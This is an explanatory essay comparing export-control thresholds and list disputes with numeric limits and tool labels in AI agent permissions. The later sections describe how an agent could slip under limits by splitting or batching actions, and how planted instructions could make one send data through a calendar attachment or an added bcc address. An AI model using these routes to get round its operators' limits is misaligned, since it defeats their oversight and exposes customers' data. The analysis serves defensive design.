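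| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit grew 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as the government tried to keep up with the market. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials expected a mass-market chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn of 2000, and widely available eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. They set the new limit slightly higher, at 28,000. If they had kept the limit of 7,000, a computer with two of the new chips would have needed a licence.

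But a widely available computer can still be useful for designing weapons. The law required the president to assess every significant military use of the computers he planned to decontrol. GAO found that his August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known uses and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new limit of 28,000. The justification for the 2002 increase also focused on availability, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit, originally a proxy for military usefulness, had come to track what manufacturers could sell.

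MTOPS also aged as a measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. In 1997, experts found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, so the rules could treat equally capable computers differently.

In April 2006, the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, following an agreement among Wassenaar's members, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). The new formula adds up the contributions of all the processors in a computer:

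adjusted peak performance = Σ (floating-point operations per cycle × cycles per second × weight)

Floating-point operations are calculations with decimal numbers, which scientific simulations use heavily. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. For example, a computer with two ordinary processors, each performing 4 operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles per second, scores 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.3 = 7.2 billion weighted operations per second. With vector processors of the same speed, it would score 21.6 billion. This was a better way to rate a single computer, but buyers could already get more power by combining several.

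### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

A cluster is a group of computers that share a job over a network. By 2000, engineers had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a buyer could import many uncontrolled computers and link them.

Suppose a weapons laboratory wanted that much power in late 2000. GAO gives a rating of about 24,000 MTOPS for a computer with four of the new chips:

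1. One computer: 24,000 < 28,000, so the exporter needs no licence.
2. Three computers: 3 × 24,000 = 72,000, which is far above the limit.
3. The laboratory could import the three computers separately and connect them after delivery.

Adding the ratings together exaggerates the cluster's speed, because the computers spend some time exchanging data. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But the necessary skills were available worldwide, and a computing facility in India already on a US list of risky buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

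GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the controls, though most did not address clusters. One was to count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Another was to use a standard speed test, but some manufacturers warned that designers could get around any test the government chose. A third was to rate a computer by its attainable performance, treating a machine with four processor slots and one chip as if all four were full. This would have stopped a buyer from importing a weak machine and adding chips later, but not from connecting several complete machines.

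### Two limits and the chips built beneath them

The October 2022 entry for AI chips had two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

(bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800) ∧ (interconnect speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second)

Bit length is the size of the numbers a chip works with, and interconnect speed is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains that the speed limit counted all a chip's inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. Interconnect speed was a sensible measure because developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips. BIS was in effect trying to control these clusters by limiting how fast their chips could exchange data.

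Nvidia's A100 narrowly exceeded the first limit, with a score of 4,992, and met the second exactly. For China, the company made the A800, which had the same computing performance but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Both chips were legal to sell. According to CSET, BIS later concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

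### The 2023 replacement

In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect limit. It kept the performance threshold, which it now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a test of performance density:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The area includes only the parts of a chip made with advanced types of transistor. The strictest part of the new entry covers a data-centre chip if:

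TPP ≥ 4,800 ∨ (TPP ≥ 1,600 ∧ performance density ≥ 5.92)

The A800 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 826 square millimetres. It fares very differently under the two rules:

| Rule | Calculation for the A800 | Limit | Reaches the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: performance | 16 × 312 = 4,992 | 4,800 | Yes |
| 2022: interconnect | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s | No, so no licence needed |
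| 2023: TPP | 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,800 | Yes, so licence needed |
| 2023: performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 5.92 | Yes |

According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS added the density test to prevent companies from buying many smaller chips that together would match a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer divided the A800's design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800, but the same density of 6.04, so each would still need a licence. With four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the density test's minimum of 1,600, so the test would not apply. Splitting a design was still possible, but the chips had to be smaller, and the buyer had to connect more of them.

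The Bureau of Industry and Security also required exporters to notify it before sending China certain chips just below the main limits, which gave officials a chance to see what manufacturers were building in that range. One part of the range started at a TPP of 2,400, and another covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both parts of the band. Nvidia based it on the large H100 design but cut its computing performance, which also lowered its density because the formula divides performance by the chip's whole area.

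The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP but could read data from memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is generating answers, and neither of the 2023 tests measured it. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. That summer, the government began to allow sales again.

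### The rules in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters still need a licence, but if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse.

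The H200's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 2022 threshold. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit existing products, as it apparently did with the A100.

The new policy guards against redesign by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer can't qualify by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,999. An independent US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, and a product's sales to China and Macau can't exceed half its US sales. The outcome also depends on how officials apply the rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

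The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also limits combined computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the combined rating of about 758 H200s, to companies based in China and the other listed countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from avoiding restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

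A provider can't avoid the limit just by dividing the work between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. This comes much closer to solving the clustering problem than the MTOPS limits did. But the limit's reach now depends on the meaning of "linked", and the law firm advises companies with several sites to consider isolating the computers used by customers from the listed countries.

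KPMG quotes BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which is based partly on collective capacity within 41,600 cubic feet. On a literal reading, a builder could avoid the definition by spreading the same computers over a larger space.

### Drift and redesign

A control with a fixed threshold covers too much once ordinary technology passes that threshold, as a limit of 7,000 MTOPS would have done by late 2000. Manufacturers can also deliberately design products to fall just below the threshold, so that the control covers too little, as happened with the A800 under the 2022 rule.

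The remedies also conflict. Raising the threshold corrects for drift but lets manufacturers build more powerful uncontrolled products. Lowering it catches more redesigned products, but ordinary technology then passes it sooner. BIS avoided this conflict in 2023 by changing what it measured. The new measure caught the A800, whose only weakness was its interconnect speed, but redesign continued because Nvidia could also read the new formula.

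The effect of a redesign depends on what the manufacturer has to give up. The A800 has a third less interconnect speed than the A100 but the same computing performance, while the H20 has 85% less computing performance than the H100. A laboratory would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, along with the space, power and networking to run them. A threshold can therefore be effective even when every manufacturer builds to just below it, provided it measures something the buyer needs.

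### The case for thresholds

An exporter can check a product against a numerical threshold before shipping it. Intel publishes performance figures for its processors based on the export formulas, so customers don't need to calculate them. But numerical thresholds can still be hard to apply. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the chip calculation.

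Limits that also depend on the customer have a worse record. In 1996, exporters to tier 3 countries needed a licence at 2,000 MTOPS for a military buyer and above 7,000 for a civilian one. The exporters had to decide which kind of buyer they had. The next year, companies sent several powerful computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before such sales. A single limit would have been easier to apply, but it would have been either stricter for civilian buyers or looser for military ones.

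Thresholds can also slow an adversary without stopping it. In 1998, GAO concluded that tier 3 countries couldn't get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, so the US limit still made these machines harder to get. Clusters later made that computing power more accessible, but building and running one still took time and skilled labour that an off-the-shelf supercomputer would have saved. How much this delayed any weapons programme is hard to know. The 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments couldn't determine which countries were able to use such computers productively, because the government wasn't collecting this information systematically.

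### Numbers in agent permissions

Companies can set numerical limits in an agent's permissions too. ToolFence limits how many times an agent may use a capability, and OpenFGA can end a permission after a set number of calls. A company might also limit the size of a payment, the number of records in a query or the number of files an agent can delete without asking.

These numbers rise as agents do more work. Suppose the sales agent can read 100 customer records per query, which is enough for a weekly report. When the company later asks it to prepare reports for every region, it keeps reaching the limit. An administrator who raises the number after each complaint repeats the mistake of the MTOPS increases, because the limit then follows demand and nobody asks how much harm the agent could do with the larger number.

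A limit can also loosen while its number stays the same. Sixty calls a minute is a tight restriction if each call opens one record, but a loose one after a software update lets each call export a whole table. Like MTOPS, the call count then no longer tracks the effect that matters.

### Splitting an action

An agent can often pass under a limit by dividing one large action into several small ones. Some limits have the opposite weakness, and an agent can get past them by combining many actions into one:

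| Limit | How an agent could pass under it | A better quantity to limit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | Pay an $1,800 invoice in four instalments of $450 | Total spending over 30 days |
| 100 records per query | Run 500 queries to copy 50,000 records | Different records read over a week |
| 60 calls per minute | Run one shell script that sends thousands of requests | Requests at the service, or data transferred |
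| 20 deletions without approval | Delete files in batches of 20, or delete the folder that holds them | Files lost, including those inside folders |
| 5 attachments per day | Put 1,000 documents in one compressed file | Documents or data sent |

Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep its Chinese customers, but an agent may split an action simply because batching large jobs is ordinary programming practice. If a host refuses a request for 5,000 records and returns an error giving the maximum as 100, the obvious next step is to ask for 100 at a time. The company therefore can't treat every series of small requests as an attack. An attacker who knows the limit can also plant an instruction that keeps each of the agent's requests within it.

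Before relying on a limit, a company can calculate the largest total the limit allows, much as the proposal for attainable performance would have rated a computer as if all its slots were full. An agent that can read 100 records per query and make 60 queries a minute can read 6,000 records a minute, or 8.64 million a day. It could copy a list of 50,000 customers in less than nine minutes.

### Limiting the total

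The usual remedy for splitting is to limit a running total. For payments, the host would apply this test:

new payment + payments in the previous 30 days ≤ monthly limit

The total should cover a rolling period. If it resets on the first of each month, an agent can spend the full amount on 31 January and again on 1 February. The total also has to cover every agent that draws on the same money, for the same reason that BIS counts linked data centres together. If forty agents each have a separate limit of $500 a day, the company could lose $20,000 in a day.

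A shared spending limit can fail if agents act at the same moment. Suppose $400 remains and two agents each request a $400 payment. If the host checks both requests before recording either, it will approve both. It can prevent this by reserving the money as part of the check and releasing it if the payment fails. A payment card with its own limit is safer, because the bank enforces that limit even on payments that never pass through the host.

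A company can count totals much more easily than an export agency can. Officials can't see a buyer connect three computers after delivery, but a company can record all the calls its agents make through its own hosts and services. It still has to decide which actions to count together. A limit on payments to each supplier fails if an attacker controls several suppliers, while a limit on all payments may stop an agent from paying an urgent, legitimate bill.

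The company could also borrow BIS's notification band. If payments above $500 need approval, the host could report any payment between $400 and $500 to a manager without delaying it. The four instalments of $450 would then be easy to spot. An agent could avoid the band by paying $300 at a time, but it would need six payments, and that would give the company more chances to notice.

A limit gives people time to intervene, even if an agent can approach it repeatedly. If the sales agent can read at most 1,000 different customer records a day and somebody checks the log every week, an attacker can copy no more than about 7,000 of the 50,000 records before the next check. This works for harm that accumulates, such as spending or bulk copying, but not for a single password or an unreleased set of accounts, since an agent can do all the damage by sending it once.

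## Who wins when a classification is disputed?

A manufacturer that can't sell its product under one classification may redesign it, as Nvidia did with its chips, or try to get the classification changed. In the United States, the most valuable change for a manufacturer is usually a move from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The State Department decides most disputes over single products. Presidents and Congress have settled the largest disputes, often in response to an accident or foreign competition rather than new information about the product.

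### Choosing between the lists

An exporter who doubts whether a product belongs on the munitions list can request a "commodity jurisdiction" determination by submitting Form DS-4076 to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The directorate consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and, where appropriate, other agencies and industry, according to *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* in the eCFR, the online federal code. A company can also use the procedure to ask the State Department to reconsider an item already on the list, which in effect asks the department to give up its own authority over the product. The department must notify Congress at least 30 days before it removes an item, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Commodity jurisdiction*.

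The stakes are clearest for a company that sells parts. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) compared the munitions rules for satellite parts with the rules that would apply on the Commerce list:

| Transaction | Munitions list | Commerce list, as proposed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to one of 36 close partners | Licence needed | Often no licence needed |
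| Resale of a foreign satellite that contains the part | New US licence needed, however minor the part | Normally no licence needed if controlled US parts make up less than 25% of the value |
| Transfer to China or another embargoed country | Prohibited | Licence needed, and normally refused, even for one specially designed connector |

If a European company builds a $100 million satellite with a $40,000 American component, the munitions rules give the US government a veto over any resale of the satellite. The company can avoid the veto by buying the component elsewhere, so the American supplier may lose the order even if the US government would have approved every resale.

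### Satellites move to Commerce and back

Commercial communications satellites moved between export control lists three times in 22 years. Kan's *China* (2003), a report for Congress, traces the first two moves. In October 1992, the State Department transferred the satellites to Commerce, except those with any of nine kinds of sensitive characteristics.

The following August, the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for shipping missile equipment to Pakistan. American companies wanted to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. The State Department argued that the sanctions blocked all the necessary licences, while Commerce argued that they blocked none. In November, President Clinton approved a compromise that let two satellites under Commerce's control go ahead but not five under the State Department's. The sanctions were supposed to punish missile sales, but their effect on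 a satellite depended on how it was classified. Two manufacturers, Hughes and Martin Marietta, had lobbied hard against the ban, and in January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites from the ban.

In October 1995, Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that his department should keep its remaining authority over these satellites. Clinton reversed the decision five months later, and the transfer took effect that autumn.

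By then, a Chinese rocket had exploded while carrying a satellite built by Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to check the Chinese explanation, so a Loral engineer chaired a review committee that included Hughes. The committee sent a draft report to all its participants, including Chinese officials, without a US licence. Loral said it had only reviewed China's finding, a faulty solder joint, and had not advised on repairs. Several classified US government studies reportedly concluded that the companies had helped China improve the guidance of its missiles, which shared technology with its space rockets.

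The *New York Times* reported the criminal investigation in April 1998. By October, Congress had passed a law returning all satellites and related items to the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. Loral later agreed to a $20 million civil settlement, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million over Hughes's conduct.

The law didn't fit the problem well. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, not the satellite. The 1996 transfer can't have caused them, because Loral's review and an earlier one by Hughes both happened before it took effect. The 1992 transfer is a more plausible cause, since Hughes had sent its findings to Commerce.

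The same law did address the actual risk by requiring the government to monitor technical discussions around foreign launches, but it defined the requirement poorly. The Departments of Defense and State describe a case in Russia where the law required the manufacturer to provide security for a table made to hold the satellite. The law didn't require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for a US rocket.

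### What the munitions label cost

American manufacturers lost business after 1999, but how much of the loss the law caused is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's lobby group, estimated that $21 billion in satellite revenue was lost between 1999 and 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The group was campaigning to change the law, and any such estimate depends on a guess about how many satellites its members would otherwise have sold.

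The Departments of Defense and State supported the industry's explanation. They found that uncertainty over US licences had encouraged foreign companies to develop satellites without American parts. The industry called these satellites "ITAR-free", after the munitions regulations. No other space-faring country treated all commercial satellites as munitions. But the departments also reported that foreign manufacturers had become more capable over the previous 15 years, so some of them would probably have won customers under any US rules.

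A survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security also suggests that export controls were only part of the problem. When the Bureau asked space companies what threatened their long-term viability, the ten most common answers included domestic and foreign competition, labour costs and variable demand, but not export controls. Larger companies often mentioned export controls, however, and some smaller ones may have had them in mind when they complained of "government regulatory burden". The surveyed companies' sales outside the United States rose 48%, from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012, while their US sales rose 17%. Those figures cover the whole space industry and only the last years of the strict rules, so they don't rule out large earlier losses by satellite manufacturers.

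The evidence that the rules wasted effort is stronger. In 2011, the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to the 36 close partners. It approved 95.7% without extra conditions and another 4% with them. The government denied or returned the remaining 0.3%, about six applications. These figures show that the controls put a great deal of harmless trade through review, though they may still have been useful for China, where the government would have refused most applications.

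### Fifteen years to correct a statute

The president could move most products to the Commerce list once their uses became mainly civilian. Satellites were the only dual-use items that the law required the government to treat as munitions. A bill to restore the president's authority was introduced in November 2011 and attracted 19 co-sponsors, according to the Satellite Industry Association. The two departments recommended the same change in April 2012, and Congress made it in a law that President Obama signed in January 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) published the new rules in May 2014, and most took effect on 10 November, nearly 16 years after satellites had returned to the munitions list.

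The new munitions entry relies much more on function. According to Learn Export Compliance, a training company, a satellite's capabilities and functions decide its classification, not its designer's intended customer. Some satellites designed for the military therefore left the munitions list, and some commercial ones stayed on it. In the 2012 draft, for example, an imaging satellite with fewer than 40 spectral bands stayed on the list if its aperture exceeded 0.35 metres, regardless of who used it.

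Moving the satellites off the munitions list also required changes to other rules. An existing embargo on China covered munitions, so it would no longer have applied to satellite parts. To keep blocking those exports, the departments had to recommend a new policy of refusing them.

### Drones and the unchanged text

The United States changed its treatment of large drones in another way, by leaving the international text alone and reinterpreting it. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement, founded in 1987, through which 35 countries limit exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its most sensitive class, Category I, includes any complete drone that meets this test:

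range ≥ 300 km ∧ payload ≥ 500 kg

Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, but have more flexibility over items in Category II. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States began trying to relax this test in 2017. In 2018 it proposed counting some slower drones as Category II. It revised the proposal several times in response to objections, but the members never reached consensus.

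In July 2020, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports* (2020) announced that the president would use "national discretion" instead. From then on, the United States treated selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. In effect, it added a condition to the test for the presumption of denial:

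range ≥ 300 km ∧ payload ≥ 500 kg ∧ top speed ≥ 800 km/h

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that the change helped manufacturers of drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, which fly below the speed threshold. The drones' range and payload had not changed, and the agreed text still put them in Category I.

On 15 September 2025, the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that a US official told Reuters the policy would stop the country from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Saudi Arabia had asked to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones that spring, and Al-Monitor (2025) lists General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril among the manufacturers that stood to gain.

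Both changes have a reasonable functional argument behind them. The regime excludes crewed aircraft, so a fighter that carries far more than 500 kilograms falls outside it, while a slow surveillance drone is treated the same as a long-range missile. Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge of the reform in 2020, said in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* that the test from the 1980s "has not held up well". Speed also matters to the regime's purpose, since a faster vehicle generally delivers a weapon more effectively.

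But the main objection is to the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing Category I for drones could later justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles. If one member can reinterpret a shared category when its manufacturers lose sales, other members can too. The White House openly hoped that they would adopt its new standard. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* instead calls the 2025 change modest and says the presumption of denial itself needs radical reform.

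### A restriction without a list entry

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did not place them under any published list entry. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the order. According to Mayer Brown, the order relied on the rule on military intelligence users and on a power to impose interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security.

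The usual test for controlled technology is whether it is needed to develop, produce or use a listed product, but the letter didn't identify any such product for the models. Anthropic therefore had no technical description to dispute. It argued instead that the government had evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws.

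Four members of Congress from both parties raised this problem in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the public notice process the law requires for emerging technologies.

The dispute ended through negotiation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the first letter easing the restrictions cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. DW reported that he withdrew the controls after Anthropic made several commitments, including to detect and address security risks proactively. Neither side had to establish whether the models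 were more dangerous than their competitors. Mayer Brown suggests the department could avoid this uncertainty by publishing technical parameters in 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce list, so that other developers would know the limits.

### What moved each item

The cases differ in what prompted the change and in who had the power to make it:

| Change | What came before it | Who made it | Time taken |
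|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites to Commerce, 1996 | Industry lobbying | President | 5 months after Christopher's refusal |
| Satellites to munitions list, 1999 | A rocket explosion and a criminal investigation | Congress | 11 months after the first press report |
| Satellites back to Commerce, 2014 | Lost sales and stronger foreign suppliers | Congress, then the departments | Nearly 16 years after the return to the munitions list |
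| Slower drones, 2020 | Foreign competition and failed negotiations | President | 3 years after the first US proposal |
| Drones reviewed like fighters, 2025 | Foreign competition and a large pending order | State Department | 8 years after the first US proposal |
| Controls on AI models withdrawn, 2026 | Promises by the developer | Commerce Department | 18 days after the order |

The satellites' capabilities did not change when they moved between lists in 1996 and 1999. Companies, departments and politicians fought over which list the satellites belonged on because the two lists led to different licences, and the difference had large consequences. Encryption attracted similar pressure before it left the munitions list.

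Alarm also prompted action faster than commercial losses did, because a scandal gives politicians a reason to act within months, while lost sales build up slowly and have several possible causes. A label will therefore tend to stay too strict if anyone can tighten it quickly but only Congress can loosen it.

The satellite correction took so long partly because of the statute, but also because many members of Congress worried about China's missiles and the State and Commerce Departments were competing for control over exports. The drone case shows that an agreement can be just as hard to change as a law if every member has to consent. An advantage of a label that is hard to change is that lobbyists have trouble changing it too. Anyone who thinks Clinton was wrong to overrule Christopher could see the 1999 law as a safeguard against another such reversal. The AI order shows the risk of giving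 one official wide discretion. That discretion allowed the department to correct the order in 18 days, but it had also let the official impose it without published criteria.

### A tool maker with two possible labels

Suppose the sales company buys a tool called `calendar.create_event` from a software company. The tool books meetings and emails the invitations, which can go to any address and include a note and an attachment. The sales company lets its agents "manage calendars" without approval, but a manager must approve every call that can "send data outside the organisation". If the agents send 300 invitations a week and each approval takes a minute, a manager would spend five hours a week on approvals under the stricter label.

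The vendor has a strong incentive to get the lighter label, and it can pursue it in several ways:

| What the vendor does | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| Removes notes and attachments, and limits invitations to company addresses | The lighter label becomes accurate |
| Offers one tool that books meetings and another that emails invitations | Each tool can have an accurate label, but the second still needs approval |
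| Describes the tool as "creates calendar events" and doesn't mention email | The lighter label looks accurate but isn't |
| Sets `openWorldHint` to false because an invitation is "part of the calendar" | The client may skip a check it would otherwise make |
| Points out that a competitor's identical tool has the lighter label | The company may relax a correct label to match a wrong one |

A vendor may be able to get a lighter label without lying. Existing categories are vague enough that reasonable people already disagree about how to classify email, so the vendor can choose the most favourable reading. Its buyers may support that choice, because a manager who spends five hours a week on approvals wants the lighter label as much as the vendor does. Nobody in the conversation represents the customers whose data might leak.

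Honest vendors can lose business in this situation, much as American satellite suppliers did. If one vendor declares that its tool sends email and a competitor doesn't declare that its own tool does too, buyers will find the competitor's tool more convenient. Because of the strict label, agents then end up using a tool that does the same thing with less scrutiny.

A leak would create pressure in the opposite direction. If an agent sent the customer list to a stranger as a meeting attachment, the sales company might require approval for every calendar tool, including one that only checks when people are free. Like the 1999 law, that rule would restrict the product involved rather than the action that caused the harm.

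The company can reduce both kinds of pressure by requiring fewer approvals under the label. If it requires approval only for invitations that go outside the company with a note or an attachment, a manager will have to review perhaps 12 of the 300. The vendor then has much less to gain by disguising what the tool does.

If the company still wants to make an exception, it should change the rule for that tool and leave the label alone. The tool can still send data outside the organisation, whether or not it needs approval to do so. Other rules may also depend on the label, as the China embargo depended on the munitions list. If the company relabels the tool as "manage calendars", a rule that blocks outside communication after an agent has read private data and a web page will no longer apply to the tool. The manager who wanted fewer approval requests could remove the company's protection against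 a planted instruction without realising it.

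## Does the comparison with export controls hold, and who would maintain the categories?

Export controls and functional permissions both use categories to sort products that the people who wrote the categories have never seen. But a licensing office works very differently from an agent's host, so not every lesson from export control carries over.

| | Export controls | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|
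| Time to decide one case | Often weeks or months | Milliseconds, unless a person has to approve |
| Time to change a category | Up to four years for an international list | Minutes within one company |
| What the label describes | Usually a finished product | Software that its publisher can change at any time |
| Who enforces the rule | Officials, prosecutors and courts | Host software, credentials and filters |
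| What happens after approval | Officials often can't see how the buyer uses the item | The company can log every call |
| Who checks the label | The exporter, who risks legal penalties | Often nobody |

### Fast decisions and slow standards

A licensing officer who has doubts about a sale can ask about the buyer, consult another department and attach conditions. A host that decides in milliseconds can only apply rules written in advance. Catch-all controls depend on someone investigating the buyer's purpose, so they transfer poorly to agents. The wording of each category also matters more for agents, because no officer will later correct a category that is too broad.

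The sales company could send doubtful calls to a manager, but only a few. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" by reflex. It compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone so many login notifications that the person eventually approves one.

A company can correct a wrong category much faster than governments can. Evans (2019), in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, puts the delay between identifying a new technology and agreeing on international controls at up to four years. The Wassenaar Arrangement needs at least a year to change its lists, and the United States then takes eight and a half months on average to adopt the changes. The sales company could split a category in an afternoon, so it has little excuse for letting an error last as long as the satellite rules did.

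Much of this advantage disappears when many companies share a vocabulary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced four behavioural hints in March 2025, and its July 2026 schema still had the same four, although developers had proposed several more. Its maintainers kept the set small on purpose, so the delay isn't simply a failure to agree. But a private standards process can take more than a year to settle a few labels, too.

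### Tools that change under the same label

A drone doesn't gain range after its exporter has classified it unless somebody modifies it, but a tool's publisher can change what the tool does overnight without changing its name or label. Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, counts it as drift when a tool stops behaving as its published definition describes, or when the publisher changes the definition after someone has relied on it.

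Suppose the sales company's mail provider adds a feature over a weekend:

1. On Friday, an administrator reads the definition of `mail_b.deliver_message`. She labels it as a tool that sends messages and records that the `to` argument holds the recipients.
2. On Sunday, the provider adds an optional `bcc` argument for hidden recipients.
3. On Monday, a planted instruction persuades the agent to put an outside address in `bcc`. The host checks `to`, finds only the sales managers and allows the call.

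The label is now incomplete, even though everyone except the attacker acted reasonably. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. An MCP server that supports change notices should notify clients when its list of tools changes. But the tool definitions carry no version number or digest (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does), so the protocol gives the host no way to link Friday's decision to the tool it calls on Monday. The host could refuse any argument the administrator hadn't reviewed, which would stop this attack but wouldn't protect against a change in the provider's code.

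Drift is therefore a bigger problem for agents than for exports. A single publisher's update can make a tool's label out of date, whereas the limits on computers went out of date through market changes that officials could foresee from manufacturers' plans.

The number of tools makes a classification harder to maintain. Stein's count implies about 11,000 new public tools a month, while Wassenaar's members consider about 60 proposals a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one proposal can change a description that covers thousands of products. But they suggest that a committee could maintain a list of categories if others did much of the work of labelling individual tools.

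### Penalties and records

Fear of prosecution helps keep exporters honest, but a company that relies on publishers' labels can't count on publishers having the same fear. Its host can block a forbidden call before it happens, though, so the company doesn't have to rely on deterrence alone.

Logs also help, but Pelov points out that a record of requests and replies in ordinary prose needs someone to interpret it, and two reviewers may disagree. If each call follows a fixed format and the log includes the version of the definition that applied, a program can check the log years later.

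MCP is particularly weak at reporting errors. It returns a tool's failure as text for the model to read, and no standard field shows whether the tool had already done part of the job. If the mail tool reached three of six managers before it failed, the agent might try again and send those three a second copy. With a payment tool, the same mistake would cost money, and the log might not show clearly what had happened.

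### The bodies that could maintain a shared list

None of the main candidates can force agent software to follow its categories. CAISI has the strongest claim to write general definitions, since it has already published two taxonomies. In February, it announced NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), under which government staff hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines, while industry is supposed to lead work on the standards themselves. The initiative also supports open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity.

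CAISI asked the public about agent security as well. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. A common set of categories would help with all three, especially sharing reports of flaws, but a publisher could ignore the categories without penalty.

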